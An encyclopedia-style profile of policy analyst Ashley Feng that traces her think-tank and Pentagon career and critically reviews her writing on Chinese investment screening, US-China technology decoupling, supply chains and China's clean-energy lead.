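# Ashley Feng: career and writing on US-China economic and technology competition

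## Who is Ashley Feng, and what posts has Feng held?

Ashley Feng is an American analyst of China's economic policy and US-China economic rivalry. She worked from about 2018 to 2020 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. She later joined the China policy team in the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. Most of her published work concerns economic statecraft, the use of trade, investment and finance to pursue foreign policy or security aims.

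Much of that work consists of short articles for policy readers. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, lists five from its journal *China Brief* on its author page, *Ashley Feng*. One covers China's lead in clean energy manufacturing, and two cover Chinese investment in Europe and in Australia, India and Japan. The other two form a two-part article on supply chains and decoupling, the reduction of trade, investment and technology links between the US and Chinese economies. Feng also contributed to longer CNAS reports, and her work or commentary has appeared in *Foreign Policy*, *Fortune*, NPR and CNBC, among other outlets, according to CNAS's staff biography, *Ashley Feng*.

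### Education and first posts

Feng has a bachelor's degree in government and politics and geographical sciences from the University of Maryland. She graduated in about 2016, judging by a notice her former department posted on 8 February 2019, *Former GVPT Undergrad Ashley Feng Publishes Article in Foreign Policy*, which put her graduation three years earlier. The notice announced her article on whether Chinese companies work for the Communist Party. She speaks fluent Mandarin.

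Before her first think-tank job, Feng spent time at four public bodies: the National Defense University, which trains military officers and civilian officials; the Congressional Research Service, which writes non-partisan analysis for members of Congress; the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which monitors human rights and the rule of law in China; and the China Affairs office of the US Trade Representative, the agency that negotiates American trade agreements. Of the four, the China Affairs office's work was closest to what Feng later wrote about.

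CNAS uses "worked" for all four placements, while an author note in World Politics Review uses "interned". "Interned" is probably more accurate, because four regular jobs would hardly fit around a degree in about 2016 and a further post before late 2018. Neither biography dates the four placements.

Feng was also a research associate for China studies at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank and membership organisation based in New York. She worked there on US policy toward China and Chinese foreign policy, then narrowed her focus to trade, investment and technology when she moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

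### At CNAS

No biography gives the dates of Feng's job at CNAS, so they have to be estimated from bylines and announcements. The earliest is her byline on *Quad Restrictions*, a Jamestown Foundation article on Chinese investment that she wrote with the energy analyst Sagatom Saha. The byline lists her as a research assistant, and CNAS's notice of the article is dated 20 November 2018. She still had that title when the University of Maryland posted its notice in February 2019.

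Feng was a research associate by 12 August 2019, when CNAS published *Could the trade war with China topple the US oil sanctions framework?* (2019), which announced an S&P Global podcast with her and Neil Bhatiya, a colleague from the same programme. They discussed whether the tariff dispute might push China to disregard American sanctions and keep importing oil from Iran and Venezuela. She was therefore promoted between February and August 2019.

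Feng also appeared on *Brussels Sprouts*, CNAS's podcast on Europe and transatlantic security. In the episode of 27 March 2020, she and Kristine Lee of the Asia-Pacific Security Program explained China's response to COVID-19 to the hosts, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Jim Townsend. In its announcement, CNAS (2020) gave Feng's title as research associate. The latest dated evidence of her time there is CNAS's *Sharper* (2020), a 12 August 2020 digest of the centre's work on China, which includes Feng among its experts.

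Feng did all of this work in CNAS's Energy, Economics, and Security Program, not its Technology and National Security Program, though she wrote about technology competition. *Rising to the China Challenge* (Ratner, Kliman and colleagues, 2019), a CNAS assessment for Congress, lists her as an author under energy and economics, along with Bhatiya and the programme's director, Elizabeth Rosenberg. It lists Paul Scharre, Martijn Rasser and two research assistants under technology.

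Feng's programme began as the Energy, Environment, and Security Program. It took its present name in January 2015, when CNAS (2015) announced that it would give more attention to energy markets and to economic measures such as sanctions and trade policy. The programme planned to begin its work on economic statecraft with sanctions and trade controls, which CNAS called "the coercive financial tools of national security". The technology programme instead focuses on the technologies themselves. CNAS's *Technology & National Security*, a description of the programme from late 2026, lists several, including artificial intelligence, biotechnology, digital infrastructure and quantum science.

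The two programmes share subjects, and an analyst of export restrictions can work in either. CNAS files a recent commentary on selling AI chips to China under both. Feng came to such questions from the economic side, through tariffs, investment rules and licences.

The best guide to what the job involved is a pair of later recruitment notices, neither for Feng's own position. CNAS's *Research Assistant/Research Associate, Energy, Economics, and Security Program*, which is undated, lists the same basic duties for assistants and associates, though associates work with more autonomy and need several years of full-time experience. The duties include reviewing literature, drafting sections of reports, and publishing commentary in outside outlets. They also include a good deal of support work: editing, budgets, grant reports, events, and the programme director's meetings. A similar notice with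 a closing date in July 2022, CNAS's *Research Assistant/Research Associate*, was for a "lead junior researcher" on sanctions who would write or co-write papers.

If the post was much the same in 2019, Feng was a junior researcher who could publish under her own name. In that case, her articles are better evidence of her views than the large team reports. CNAS takes no institutional positions and attributes the views in its publications, including these reports, to their authors.

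### After CNAS

Feng left CNAS between August 2020 and 28 January 2021, when the defence news site Defense One published an article she wrote with Edward Fishman on Chinese sanctions. Her author page on the site, *Ashley Feng*, describes her as an independent analyst of US-China economic statecraft and gives her CNAS post as a past position. CNAS also lists the article among her publications, but that does not show she still worked there.

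She then became a nonresident fellow, an outside affiliate rather than a staff member, in the Global China Hub of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. The council's biography, *Ashley Feng*, now describes her as a former fellow who "recently joined" the Defense Department team and as a master's student in Asian studies at Georgetown University.

The biography is undated, and its only indication of when Feng was appointed is the word "recently." No official or institutional source appears to date the appointment or show a later post. Feng probably started after January 2021, judging by the Defense One description. The public record does not show whether she still works at the Pentagon in late 2026 or has finished the Georgetown degree.

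Feng presumably joined the Office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Indo-Pacific Security Affairs, although the Atlantic Council does not name the office. The Department of War's *Chad Sbragia*, a biography of a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for China, places his post in that office. Sbragia advised the department's leaders on China policy. (The Pentagon has used the name Department of War since 2025.) The office now groups China with Taiwan and Mongolia, according to the Department of War's *Assistant Secretary of War for Indo-Pacific Security Affairs*. It advises on security strategy and oversees security cooperation in the region, including arms sales. Feng's duties there are not public, so only the work she published before she joined can be assessed.

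### The policy tools in Feng's writing

Understanding most of that work requires some knowledge of how Washington restricts trade and investment. Export controls require a government licence to sell certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for items with both civilian and military uses. In April 2026 the bureau was still leading American measures on technology rivalry with China, according to *U.S.-China Tensions* (2026), a guide for business by the law firm Debevoise.

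Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the buyer and the intended use. For example, a firm may need a licence to ship a machine tool to China but not to Canada. The rules also cover some foreign-made products that contain enough American parts or depend on American technology. They also treat a company in the United States as exporting when it shares controlled know-how with certain foreign nationals there.

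The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to particular buyers by naming foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. For a listed company, the requirement often covers everything under Commerce's export rules, including ordinary parts that another Chinese customer could buy without a licence. Officials often start with a presumption of refusal. A committee from several departments, including Defense, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Listing is still narrower than a general ban on business, because Commerce can grant licences and the company can still sell its own products to Americans under the list.

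The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for security risks. The concern is that a buyer who cannot get an export licence for a technology might instead acquire the company that makes it, or a large enough share to learn how it works.

Feng and Saha overstated CFIUS's power when they wrote in the Jamestown Foundation article that it can block transactions on its own authority, unlike Australia's review board, which only advises the country's treasurer. Only the US president can prohibit a deal. CFIUS can negotiate conditions, suspend a transaction during its review, and refer the case to the president, though companies often give up before the case gets that far. The two systems are more alike than the article suggested, since in both an elected politician holds the formal power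 to forbid a deal.

Congress strengthened controls on both foreign investment and exports in the annual defence act that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. One part of it, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), dealt with investment, and another, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), dealt with exports. The defence act also required the assessment that became *Rising to the China Challenge*.

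Before FIRRMA, CFIUS could generally review a deal only if it might give a foreign investor control of an American business. An investor could buy a small stake in a chip start-up, take a board seat and learn a great deal without a review. FIRRMA extended reviews to minority stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gains certain rights, such as a board seat or access to technical information. It also let CFIUS review some purchases of property near military bases and other sensitive sites, and required advance notice of certain deals. Filing had previously been voluntary.

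ECRA gave export controls a permanent legal basis. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the rules in force through emergency powers. The new act also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security and to control their export. FIRRMA counts any technology controlled under that provision as critical, so a new export control can widen the range of investments that CFIUS may examine.

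Liz Cannon, who formerly ran a Commerce Department office on information technology, described one of the remaining gaps in The Wire China's *Liz Cannon on How the U.S. Government Considers Chinese Tech*. Cannon said that CFIUS looks largely at investment in the United States, and that no authority had been able to examine the commercial technology sector broadly for security risks. For instance, the sale of a Chinese-made router in an American shop involves neither an export from the United States nor an investment in it.

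Restrictions on foreign direct investment reached a worldwide high in 2020, according to the research organisation CNA, as European and Indo-Pacific countries joined the United States in limiting investment in strategic technologies.

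## How did Feng judge the security risks of Chinese companies and investment?

Feng argued that Western governments should not assume every Chinese company works for the Communist Party, though she thought outsiders would often struggle to tell which ones did. She and Saha wanted American partners to stay open to foreign investment but examine deals in sensitive sectors before they closed.

### Do Chinese companies work for the party?

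Feng set out her view of Chinese companies in *We Can't Tell if Chinese Firms Work for the Party*, published in Foreign Policy in 2019. Ten days before it appeared, on 28 January, the US Justice Department had announced two indictments against Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei had tried to steal information from the phone company T-Mobile and had committed fraud to evade American sanctions on Iran. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the case involved no alleged crime by the Chinese Communist Party, but added that China's Cybersecurity Law obliged Huawei and other Chinese companies to give the government access to their data. To Feng, the remark reflected a new and widely held view in Washington that the party controls all Chinese companies.

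That view rested largely on two laws. The 2015 National Security Law requires everyone in China, including companies, "to maintain national security". Article 28 of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, including telecommunications firms such as Huawei, to give "technical support and assistance" to the government offices that protect national security. Feng called this language vague, and wrote that the FBI and other agencies had taken it to mean that every Chinese company is under the government's direct orders. That reading goes well beyond the words she quoted, which require assistance only from network operators and leave open what the assistance includes.

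Feng argued against automatically suspecting Chinese firms, because they still make their own business decisions. According to the University of Maryland's summary of her argument, their interests also differ from the party's in many ways. Yet she thought the lines between private and state-owned firms were "dangerously blurred". Besides the laws, she pointed to administrative guidelines, unwritten rules and the party committees inside companies. She therefore proposed steps American policymakers could take to make these relationships more transparent.

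A critic could accept all of this and still treat every Chinese supplier as a risk. A country buying telephone network equipment needs to know whether the supplier could refuse an order from China's security services, and years of ordinary commercial behaviour do not show that it could. C4ADS (2022), a Washington research group, saw the danger in China's system as a whole. It argued that Chinese companies expose other countries to the party-state's role in the economy, which lacks the due process and clear legal limits of liberal democracies. If that is right, more transparency would help only a little, because ownership records cannot show how a company would respond to a future order.

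China's government denied having such a power over its companies, and on 18 February 2019 a foreign ministry spokesperson condemned the suggestion that Beijing makes technology firms share data from their equipment or networks. Grauer (2019) noted in the Toronto Star report *Beijing's denial of Huawei control bucks expert analysis* that leading Western intelligence and policy experts had said the opposite. The denial is weak evidence, since a government with that power would have good reason to deny it.

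The objection is strong for telephone networks but much weaker for businesses such as chain stores, where an order from Beijing could do less harm. Feng opposed drawing a single conclusion about all Chinese companies, which leaves room for strict rules in particular sectors.

Later research mostly supports her claim that the lines are blurred. CNAS's *Against Atrophy* (2019) reported that foreign companies in China began to notice party organisations in their daily business in 2015. Some joint ventures faced demands to write the party organisation into their articles of association, which would give it legal standing in running the company. Party representatives in some foreign firms wanted a say in layoffs and promotions.

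In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Arterburn (2021) explained why even private Chinese firms have close ties to officials. Local governments compete to attract companies and offer them "special deals", which can provide protections that formal institutions may not. A private firm may therefore keep ties to the state to stay in business, and these ties do not necessarily mean that the party directs its decisions. Arterburn concluded that the labels "state-owned" and "private" are too simple for such companies.

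The blanket view lasted well beyond the Huawei case. In August 2020 Keith Krach, a State Department official, urged American universities to consider selling their shares in Chinese companies and warned of the Chinese Communist Party's "authoritarian influence". Good Authority's *The State Department says the Chinese Communist Party controls Chinese companies* (2020) compared that warning with specialist research, which had found that the government's role was expanding in both Chinese technology firms and foreign multinationals.

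Feng had stressed how American officials read vague laws, while Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022) explained foreign suspicion more by what the party had done. They argued that the party acted to protect its rule from threats at home and abroad, which made other governments feel less secure. Those governments then restricted Chinese firms, and security competition followed. The party's actions make the suspicion easier to understand, but they do not justify treating every company alike.

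### Why Feng and Saha started with Japan

A government that cannot tell who is behind a buyer can still examine what the buyer wants to acquire. In their November 2018 Jamestown Foundation article, Feng and Saha compared ways of doing this in Japan, Australia and India, which form the Quad security partnership with the United States. They warned that Chinese investment in energy, transport and communications could give Beijing technology, data and infrastructure with military uses. They said it could also set regional governments against national ones and turn local businesses into lobbyists for Beijing.

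They started with Japan because they thought it had accepted some Chinese investment without exposing itself to security risks. Japan's 1949 foreign exchange and trade law required foreign investors to report purchases of more than 10 per cent of a company. In critical industries such as defence, energy and high technology, investors also had to notify the finance ministry in advance (by six months, according to the article). The ministry and the departments responsible for each industry could then attach conditions to the investment or cancel it.

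The article's main Japanese example was high-speed trains. Japanese companies had formed joint ventures with Chinese partners and later competed in other countries against their own designs, which Feng and Saha said the partners had stolen. The honorary chairman of the Central Japan Railway Company called the transfer of technology to China "a huge mistake". This is a good argument for caution about sharing technology but a poor one for Japan's investment law, because a law on foreign purchases of Japanese companies would not have covered designs shared through partnerships.

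The rest of the evidence for Japan is also thin. Chinese firms invested only $996 million there in 2017, and Feng and Saha attributed the low interest partly to distrust between the two countries. In a poll they cited, about 30 per cent of respondents opposed cooperating with China's economic plans and fewer than 9 per cent were in favour. With so few deals to review, it is hard to know how well the law would have handled more. They also wrote that no Chinese investment had gone into sensitive sectors, but they listed finance and technology among the sectors that had received it, and both are on their list of industries that needed advance review.

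### Australia and the Port of Darwin

Australia was a harder case because its economy depends heavily on foreign capital and its state governments often want Chinese money more than the national government does. Until 2017, the Australian treasury judged each foreign investment proposal individually, without a predefined list of critical sectors.

In 2015 the Northern Territory's government leased the Port of Darwin for 99 years to Landbridge, a Chinese company that Feng and Saha linked to the party and the Chinese military. More than 1,000 US Marines were stationed there, and American supply ships used the port. State and territory governments could then sell critical infrastructure without national approval, and only low-level defence officials reviewed the deal. President Obama raised it with Australia's prime minister. The lease guaranteed the Australian navy full access for only about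 the first 25 years.

The national government closed the loophole in March 2016. That August it stopped New South Wales from selling Ausgrid, a large electricity distributor in the state, to State Grid, a Chinese state-owned utility. Feng and Saha explained the refusal by writing that Ausgrid operates Pine Gap, a joint US-Australian intelligence base, but the two governments run the base, which is in the Northern Territory. The mistake does not change their main point that Australia had begun to block deals of a kind it had recently allowed.

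Australia then set up a centre to keep a confidential register of high-risk assets, and a 2018 law let the government intervene directly in critical infrastructure. Feng and Saha thought it was too early to judge the reforms. The state of Victoria had just signed up to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, without going through the national government.

Landbridge still held the Darwin lease in November 2026. A review after the 2022 election found existing monitoring sufficient and no need to change or cancel the lease, according to the summary in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Review*. The government accepted that advice, but AFP's *Australia to buy Darwin port lease from Chinese firm* (2025) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced a plan to buy back control of the port.

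In April 2026 Landbridge took the dispute to the World Bank's tribunal for investment cases, accusing Australia of breaching its free trade agreement with China. Albanese spoke of negotiations in November, but Landbridge denied that any were under way and said it was not a willing seller, according to The Maritime Executive's *Darwin Port Arbitration Proceeds as Landbridge Denies Lease Negotiations*.

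Feng and Saha recommended reviewing deals before they close, and eleven years of argument over one port support that advice. The evidence for their view of the danger is weaker. Landbridge says that three government reviews found no national security reason to intervene. Feng and Saha had noted that an earlier Landbridge port investment in Panama coincided with Panama's switch of diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing, but the timing alone does not show that the company had any part in it.

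### India's change of course

Feng and Saha were most worried about India, which was loosening its foreign investment rules even after a two-month military standoff with China in 2017. Most foreign investment entered India through the "automatic route", without government approval. In May 2017 India had abolished the Foreign Investment Promotion Board, its nearest equivalent to CFIUS, and handed the remaining approvals to individual ministries. The board had been slow, but some experts doubted that the ministries could enforce the restrictions.

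Most Chinese investment in India was then going into digital start-ups, but Feng and Saha feared that critical sectors would be next. India already allowed full foreign ownership of non-nuclear power infrastructure without prior approval. It was also promoting investment in the control systems that run power networks, which an adversary could use for a cyberattack.

India tightened its rules seventeen months later, in April 2020, by requiring government approval for any investment from a country with which it shares a land border. This included investments through third countries if the ultimate owner was in one of those neighbours. The Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet approves changes in guidelines on investments from countries sharing land border* (2026) says the rule was meant to prevent opportunistic takeovers during the pandemic. Lowy Institute's *India cautiously unlocks Chinese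 investment* (2026) treats it as punishment for that year's border clashes. But the rule came two months before the deadly fighting in the Galwan Valley, so the fighting probably explains how strictly India applied the rule rather than why India adopted it.

The change confirmed the warning that India's system was too open, but India did not follow Japan's model of advance review in sensitive industries. Its rule applied to every sector and depended on the investor's nationality, so it covered a lot of harmless investment. Bhandari (2026), in *India’s Press Note 3 Gamble*, found that approvals sometimes took over a year and that global funds with only slight Chinese ownership were held up.

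The rule also did not reduce India's dependence on Chinese goods. India's trade deficit with China grew from $85 billion in 2023–24 to $99.2 billion the following year. Recorded Chinese investment since 2000 was only about $2.5 billion, or 0.3 per cent of the total, but that figure understates China's presence in start-ups. Bhandari cites a study in which 18 of India's 30 start-ups worth over $1 billion had a Chinese investor in 2020.

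India relaxed the rule in March 2026. Foreign investors can now use the automatic route if owners from neighbouring countries hold no more than 10 per cent of them and do not control them. The government also promised decisions within 60 days in some manufacturing sectors if Indians keep majority ownership and control of the company receiving the money. Companies registered in China or Hong Kong still need approval.

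By August, investors from places such as Singapore, Japan and the United States had reported 29 investments worth about 49 billion rupees under the new threshold, according to The New Indian Express' *10 per cent Chinese stake rule yields result* (2026). Since Chinese owners can hold at most a tenth of each of these investors, the old rule had probably been delaying mostly non-Chinese money. Business Standard's *Govt may ease FDI paperwork* (2026) reported that in October officials were considering reducing paperwork further.

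Bhandari doubts that a 10 per cent limit makes an investor harmless. Small shareholders in start-ups often get a board observer's seat and access to company information, and funds with several layers of ownership can hide where their money comes from. Congress extended CFIUS reviews to minority stakes in 2018 for much the same reason. An Indian chip or AI company that accepts Chinese money might also attract CFIUS's attention if it later seeks American partners. India's choices could therefore still cause the strain between partners that Feng and Saha feared.

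### Screening in Europe

Feng and Saha made a similar comparison in *Emerging EU Policies Take a Harder Look at Chinese Investments*, published in China Brief in January 2019. The European Union had agreed on a common screening framework two months earlier, but it was voluntary, and only 14 of the 28 member states had their own screening systems. The European Commission could give an opinion on a deal that affected the whole union. Feng and Saha welcomed the framework, but expected countries to apply it unevenly while Beijing continued to negotiate with them one by one.

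Germany tightened its takeover rules but still missed an important deal. In 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought Kuka, Germany's largest industrial robotics firm, after promising to protect its intellectual property and customer data. In 2017 Germany gave itself wider powers to block takeovers. Feng and Saha credited those powers with stopping the sale of Leifeld, a machine-tool maker that serves the nuclear and aerospace industries. (They dated that case to August 2016, before the powers existed, but the newspaper report they cited is from August 2018.) Yet in early 2018 the chairman of the Chinese carmaker Geely quietly built a $9 billion stake in Daimler and became its largest shareholder, and the government did not intervene.

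They recommended France's approach of examining investments case by case while remaining open to foreign capital. France had screened defence deals since 2003 and added energy, transport, health and communications in 2014, after a bid by the American company General Electric. It was also promoting "golden shares", which would give the state special voting rights in critical companies, including the power to block a takeover.

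Their most striking French example was the shipbuilder STX. President Macron temporarily nationalised it to halt a purchase by an Italian firm that had a joint venture with a Chinese state company. The sale went ahead only after France secured the right to take the shipyard back if the buyer failed to protect sensitive technology. The case is better evidence of what a determined government can do by taking ownership than of how well French screening works, and few governments could nationalise companies often.

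European governments have since become much more willing to stop Chinese takeovers. In *Europe’s door to Chinese tech investment is still ajar*, Green and Tordoir (2026) compare the 2010s to a "garage sale" of high-tech firms and judge that the period is ending. They now consider the factories that Chinese companies are building in Europe a harder problem. Feng and Saha had focused on purchases of existing European companies, so their advice is less useful for new factories, which involve no takeover that a government could block.

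## What did Feng say about separating US and Chinese technology and supply chains?

Feng argued in 2019 and 2020 that the American and Chinese economies were already separating, especially in technology, and that both governments were driving the separation. She expected China to find other ways to get the technology it wanted, so she thought restrictions alone would not keep the United States ahead. Later events largely support her view on technology, but supply chains have proved harder to separate than she and her co-authors expected.

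### The 2019 argument that decoupling had begun

Feng first made this case at length in *Welcome to the New Phase of US-China Tech Competition*, a Defense One article that CNAS announced on 3 September 2019. She wrote it with Lorand Laskai, a researcher on Chinese technology who had also been a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations. CNAS's staff page, *Lorand Laskai*, credits the article to both.

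Policymakers in Washington were then debating whether to decouple from China, and Feng and Laskai thought the debate might have come too late. Investment between the US and China had fallen to its lowest level since 2014, most sharply in technology. The American chipmakers Intel and AMD had ended or declined to extend important partnerships with Chinese organisations. The Commerce Department had also halved the number of licences that let American companies assign Chinese nationals to sensitive engineering projects.

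Feng and Laskai thought the separation came less from President Trump's tariffs than from rank-and-file policymakers, who had adopted a much wider idea of national security that included Americans' livelihoods, their personal data and the country's technological lead. In June 2019, for example, the Commerce Department put five Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List because the Chinese military might benefit from the processors they bought. CFIUS had also forced two companies to part with Chinese investors to protect users' personal data. Feng and Laskai expected such measures to last because both US political parties supported them.

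The most important case was Huawei, which the Commerce Department added to the Entity List in May 2019, along with 68 of its subsidiaries, over alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran. Feng and Laskai thought the listing had turned self-reliance from a long-term goal for Beijing into an urgent one. Laskai made a similar point about Huawei in *Foreign Affairs*, according to his biography from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

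The article's main evidence that the restrictions worked is wrong. Feng and Laskai wrote that Chinese investment in the United States had dropped by almost 90 per cent since Congress strengthened CFIUS and export controls in August 2018. Investment did fall by about that much, from a peak of $46.5 billion in 2016 to $5.4 billion in 2018, as IR Magazine's *Chinese foreign direct investment into US nosedives* (2019) reported, but most of the fall came before the reforms. Chinese companies completed $3.1 billion of direct investment in the first half of 2019, slightly more than the $2.6 billion they completed in the first half of 2018, just before the reforms, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

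Beijing was partly responsible for the collapse. *Two-Way Street* (2019), a study by Rhodium Group, the research firm behind these figures, attributed it to China's limits on investment abroad and its crackdown on heavily indebted private investors, as well as to American screening. The study estimated that Chinese investors abandoned deals worth more than $2.5 billion in 2018 because of unresolved CFIUS concerns. That fits the claim that American officials had become more suspicious, but the study attributes little of the collapse to the new laws.

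### How China would keep acquiring technology

Feng and Laskai's forecast of China's response has held up better. China had relied heavily on its economic ties with the United States to acquire technology since joining the World Trade Organization in 2001. As those ties weakened, Feng and Laskai expected China to get technology through domestic development, talent, other advanced economies and espionage.

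In China, state and military research institutes would develop replacements for critical foreign components. Chinese companies would have to accept some inferior parts or redesign their products to avoid foreign ones. Feng and Laskai expected this effort to further blur the line between private and state firms.

Feng and Laskai thought talent would be the hardest route for Washington to close. In 2017 the Trump administration blocked a bid for Lattice Semiconductor, an American maker of programmable chips, after a CFIUS review. Nearly a year later, a Chinese start-up founded by two former Lattice engineers began mass-producing similarly sophisticated programmable chips, with help from officials in Guangdong province. Blocking the sale could not stop people who knew Lattice's technology from working elsewhere. This is only one case, and Feng and Laskai offered no evidence that the blocked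 sale led to the start-up.

China could also turn to other advanced economies. It had gone to Europe for satellite technology after the United States restricted exports in the 1990s, and Huawei was already building ties with suppliers in Japan, South Korea and Europe. Feng and Laskai believed few governments were in a position to refuse China and risk losing access to its market.

They forecast more espionage partly because Germany's intelligence chief had remarked on a sharp fall in Chinese cyberespionage after Chinese companies began buying more German firms. They inferred that Beijing would return to stealing technology once it could no longer buy it. The inference is plausible, but a drop in detected attacks might also mean the attackers had become better at hiding.

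### The remedies and what became of them

Feng and Laskai wanted the United States to strengthen its own research as well as restrict China's access. They proposed expanding programmes such as the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, a chip research effort run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fields such as clean energy and telecommunications. Because the United States could not prevent Chinese engineers from going home, Feng and Laskai also wanted to give them better reasons to stay. They called for easier visas for skilled workers and wanted the FBI to do more to address Chinese Americans' fears of racial profiling.

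Under other, more administrative proposals, the Treasury and Commerce departments would appoint liaisons to explain new rules to technology companies and hear their complaints, while the Department of Homeland Security would help companies defend themselves against cyberattacks. The United States would work jointly on export controls, first with Taiwan, Japan and South Korea and eventually with every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Treasury would also help the European Union, Israel and others set up investment reviews like those of CFIUS.

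Congress did provide much more money through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which committed over $50 billion to the semiconductor industry over five years, according to an article republished by WITA, a Washington trade association. But Congress acted after a two-year supply-chain crisis, and the sum was far larger than a research programme like DARPA's would have needed.

Visa policy moved in the opposite direction. CSET has covered President Trump's decision to raise the application fee for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, to $100,000, and the government's plans to cancel Chinese students' visas, especially those of students who do sensitive research or have links to the Communist Party. If Feng and Laskai were right that talent is the hardest route to close, these measures may send China some of the people they wanted to keep.

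Allied controls on chip technology have become much stronger, though Washington often acted first and sought agreement later. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Wilse-Samson explains in *High Technology Competition* that the rules also applied to foreign-made products that use American technology. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. The Dutch government had already blocked ASML from selling its most advanced machines to Chinese buyers since 2019. Feng and Laskai had not named the Netherlands among the suppliers to approach first.

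### Washington's tools in 2020

Feng returned to the subject the next spring in a two-part article with Sagatom Saha, her co-author on Chinese investment. In *Global Supply Chains, Economic Decoupling, and U.S.-China Relations, Part 1*, Saha and Feng (2020) described how the Trump administration was loosening ties with China through tariffs, restrictions on investment and exports, and threats to use emergency powers.

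Saha and Feng concluded that tariffs had not yet caused a general exodus of companies from China, but might have more effect if they stayed high under another administration. The average American tariff on Chinese goods had risen from 3.1 per cent in January 2018 to 21 per cent, before an interim trade deal lowered it to 19.3 per cent in early 2020. China's average tariff on American goods had risen from 8 per cent to 21.1 per cent, then fallen to 20.3 per cent. Yet in an annual survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, fewer than one company in five had moved capacity out of the country or planned to.

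In August 2019 Trump "ordered" American companies to look for alternatives to China and cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block financial transfers after declaring a national emergency. Earlier presidents had used the law against hostile states and terrorist groups. Trump never formally invoked it to make companies leave China, and Saha and Feng expected a court challenge if he did. Congress would have needed a two-thirds majority in each chamber to end the emergency over his veto.

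They also pointed out that Washington had done little to limit Chinese companies' access to American capital, though officials had discussed removing some of them from American stock exchanges. In February 2019, 156 Chinese companies worth a combined $1.2 trillion were listed on the main American exchanges.

After the Huawei listing, some American companies moved the manufacture of critical technologies abroad to avoid export controls, which worked against the aim of bringing production home. This weakens the case that every break in a supply chain makes the United States more secure.

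The article's account of investment contains two mistakes. Saha and Feng wrote that Chinese investment in the United States had dropped "nearly 60 percent", from $29 billion in 2017 to $5 billion in 2018, but that is a fall of about 83 per cent. They seem to have confused it with the fall in investment in both directions, which Rhodium Group put at nearly 60 per cent. They also wrote that the drop came after Congress passed the investment law, but that law took effect only in August 2018 and the figure covers the whole year.

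Their other mistake was to give the chipmaker Broadcom's attempt to buy its American rival Qualcomm as an example of the administration blocking a Chinese company. Broadcom was Singaporean, according to the presidential order quoted by the National Law Review, and was planning to move its headquarters to the United States. Trump blocked the takeover on 12 March 2018, five months before the reforms. China did figure in the decision, as a Treasury official had warned that Chinese competitors would try to fill any gap left by a weakened Qualcomm, according to Axios' *White House blocks Broadcom's proposed purchase of Qualcomm*. The case is good evidence of the wider idea of national security, but not of restrictions on Chinese buyers.

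### China's reasons for separating

In Part 2, which the Jamestown Foundation published on 1 May 2020, Saha and Feng argued that China had been pursuing a form of decoupling since the mid-2000s under the name "indigenous innovation". A national science plan and the later Made in China 2025 programme aimed to develop technology at home and bring production and intellectual property into the country. American pressure accelerated this policy. After the Huawei listing, the party ordered government offices to remove foreign computers and software, and Huawei began designing American parts out of its phones.

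Saha and Feng also saw economic trends separating the two economies. China's workforce had been shrinking for about a decade and wages were rising, which made Southeast Asia more attractive for cheap manufacturing. They cited forecasts that China's population would peak in 2029 and that the country would lose 200 million working-age people by 2050. The population began to fall in 2022, earlier than forecast.

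Saha and Feng thought these trends left China at risk of the "middle-income trap", in which a country becomes too expensive for basic manufacturing before it can compete in advanced industries. Beijing responded by moving into more valuable products and services, where it would compete directly with American companies. Saha and Feng expected this to cause more conflict, and they expected the pandemic to make both countries warier of depending on each other.

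Their evidence that companies were leaving China is mixed. Part 2 cites a May 2019 survey by two American chambers of commerce in China, in which 40 per cent of companies planned to move at least some production out of the country. That is more than twice the share in the survey they had used a month earlier. The two surveys had different questions and were conducted at different times, and the authors did not explain the gap. Plans to move some production also give little indication of how much will leave.

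Their boldest forecast was that China would stop being the world's factory if Beijing succeeded in moving into more advanced industries. But they compared the coming competition with clean energy, where Chinese companies had overwhelmed foreign rivals by manufacturing on a huge scale. Success in advanced industries could therefore lead China to manufacture more goods, and more valuable ones.

### The clean-energy precedent

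Feng had written about that industry earlier, while she was at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *Beijing Bids to Extend its Global Clean Energy Lead*, Feng and Saha (2018) reported that China did half of the world's solar manufacturing and led in wind turbines and lithium-ion batteries. Chinese companies needed customers abroad as Beijing prepared to cut subsidies at home, and buying foreign power companies could help them secure those customers.

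Feng and Saha's main example was China Three Gorges, a state-owned energy company that had bought 21.4 per cent of Portugal's largest utility, EDP, during the eurozone debt crisis. In 2018 it tried to buy the rest. EDP had experience with offshore wind, the one major clean technology in which China lagged. They warned that ownership of foreign grids could also allow espionage or sabotage and let Chinese owners steer orders to Chinese suppliers. The takeover failed in 2019, when EDP's shareholders kept a limit on voting rights.

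The forecast that China's lead would grow was right. China now dominates solar power, batteries, electric vehicles and wind, according to Asia Society's *Can China Turn Its Clean Energy Dominance into Green Soft Power?*. In May 2026, Inside Climate News' *China Widens Its Clean Energy Lead* reported that Chinese companies were still expanding while American ones withdrew. China gained this lead without owning EDP, which suggests that cheap production mattered more than buying foreign utilities.

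### Trade, self-reliance and the truce of 2025

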